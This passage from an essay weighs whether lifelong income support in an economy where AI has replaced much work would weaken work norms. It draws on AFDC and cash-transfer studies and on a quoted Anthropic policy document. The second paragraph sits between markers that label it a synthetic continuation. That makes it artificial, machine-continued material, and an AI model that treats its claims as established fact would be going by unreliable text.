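The forecast about norms is close to a guess. Norms can collapse in the models, and rising sick-pay claims among younger Swedes may reflect a slow drift, but surveys haven't settled whether generous benefits weaken the norm even in existing welfare states. The odds of widespread passivity are low because the best tests found no sign of it. AFDC had no clear effect on women's sense of control over their lives, and people who received $1,000 a month valued work no less after three years. But nobody in those studies had been provided for since birth in a society where everyone else was too, so the odds can't be put any lower.

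The table gives no probability that people lose their leverage, because welfare research provides no basis for estimating one. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes replacing the incomes of a large share of the workforce as "novel economic territory", and the company has promised $200 million for research, including large trials of public policies. A trial that paid everyone in several towns for twenty years could show how far norms spread between neighbours, but not what happens to people whose work nobody needs, because the towns would still belong to a country that needed workers.
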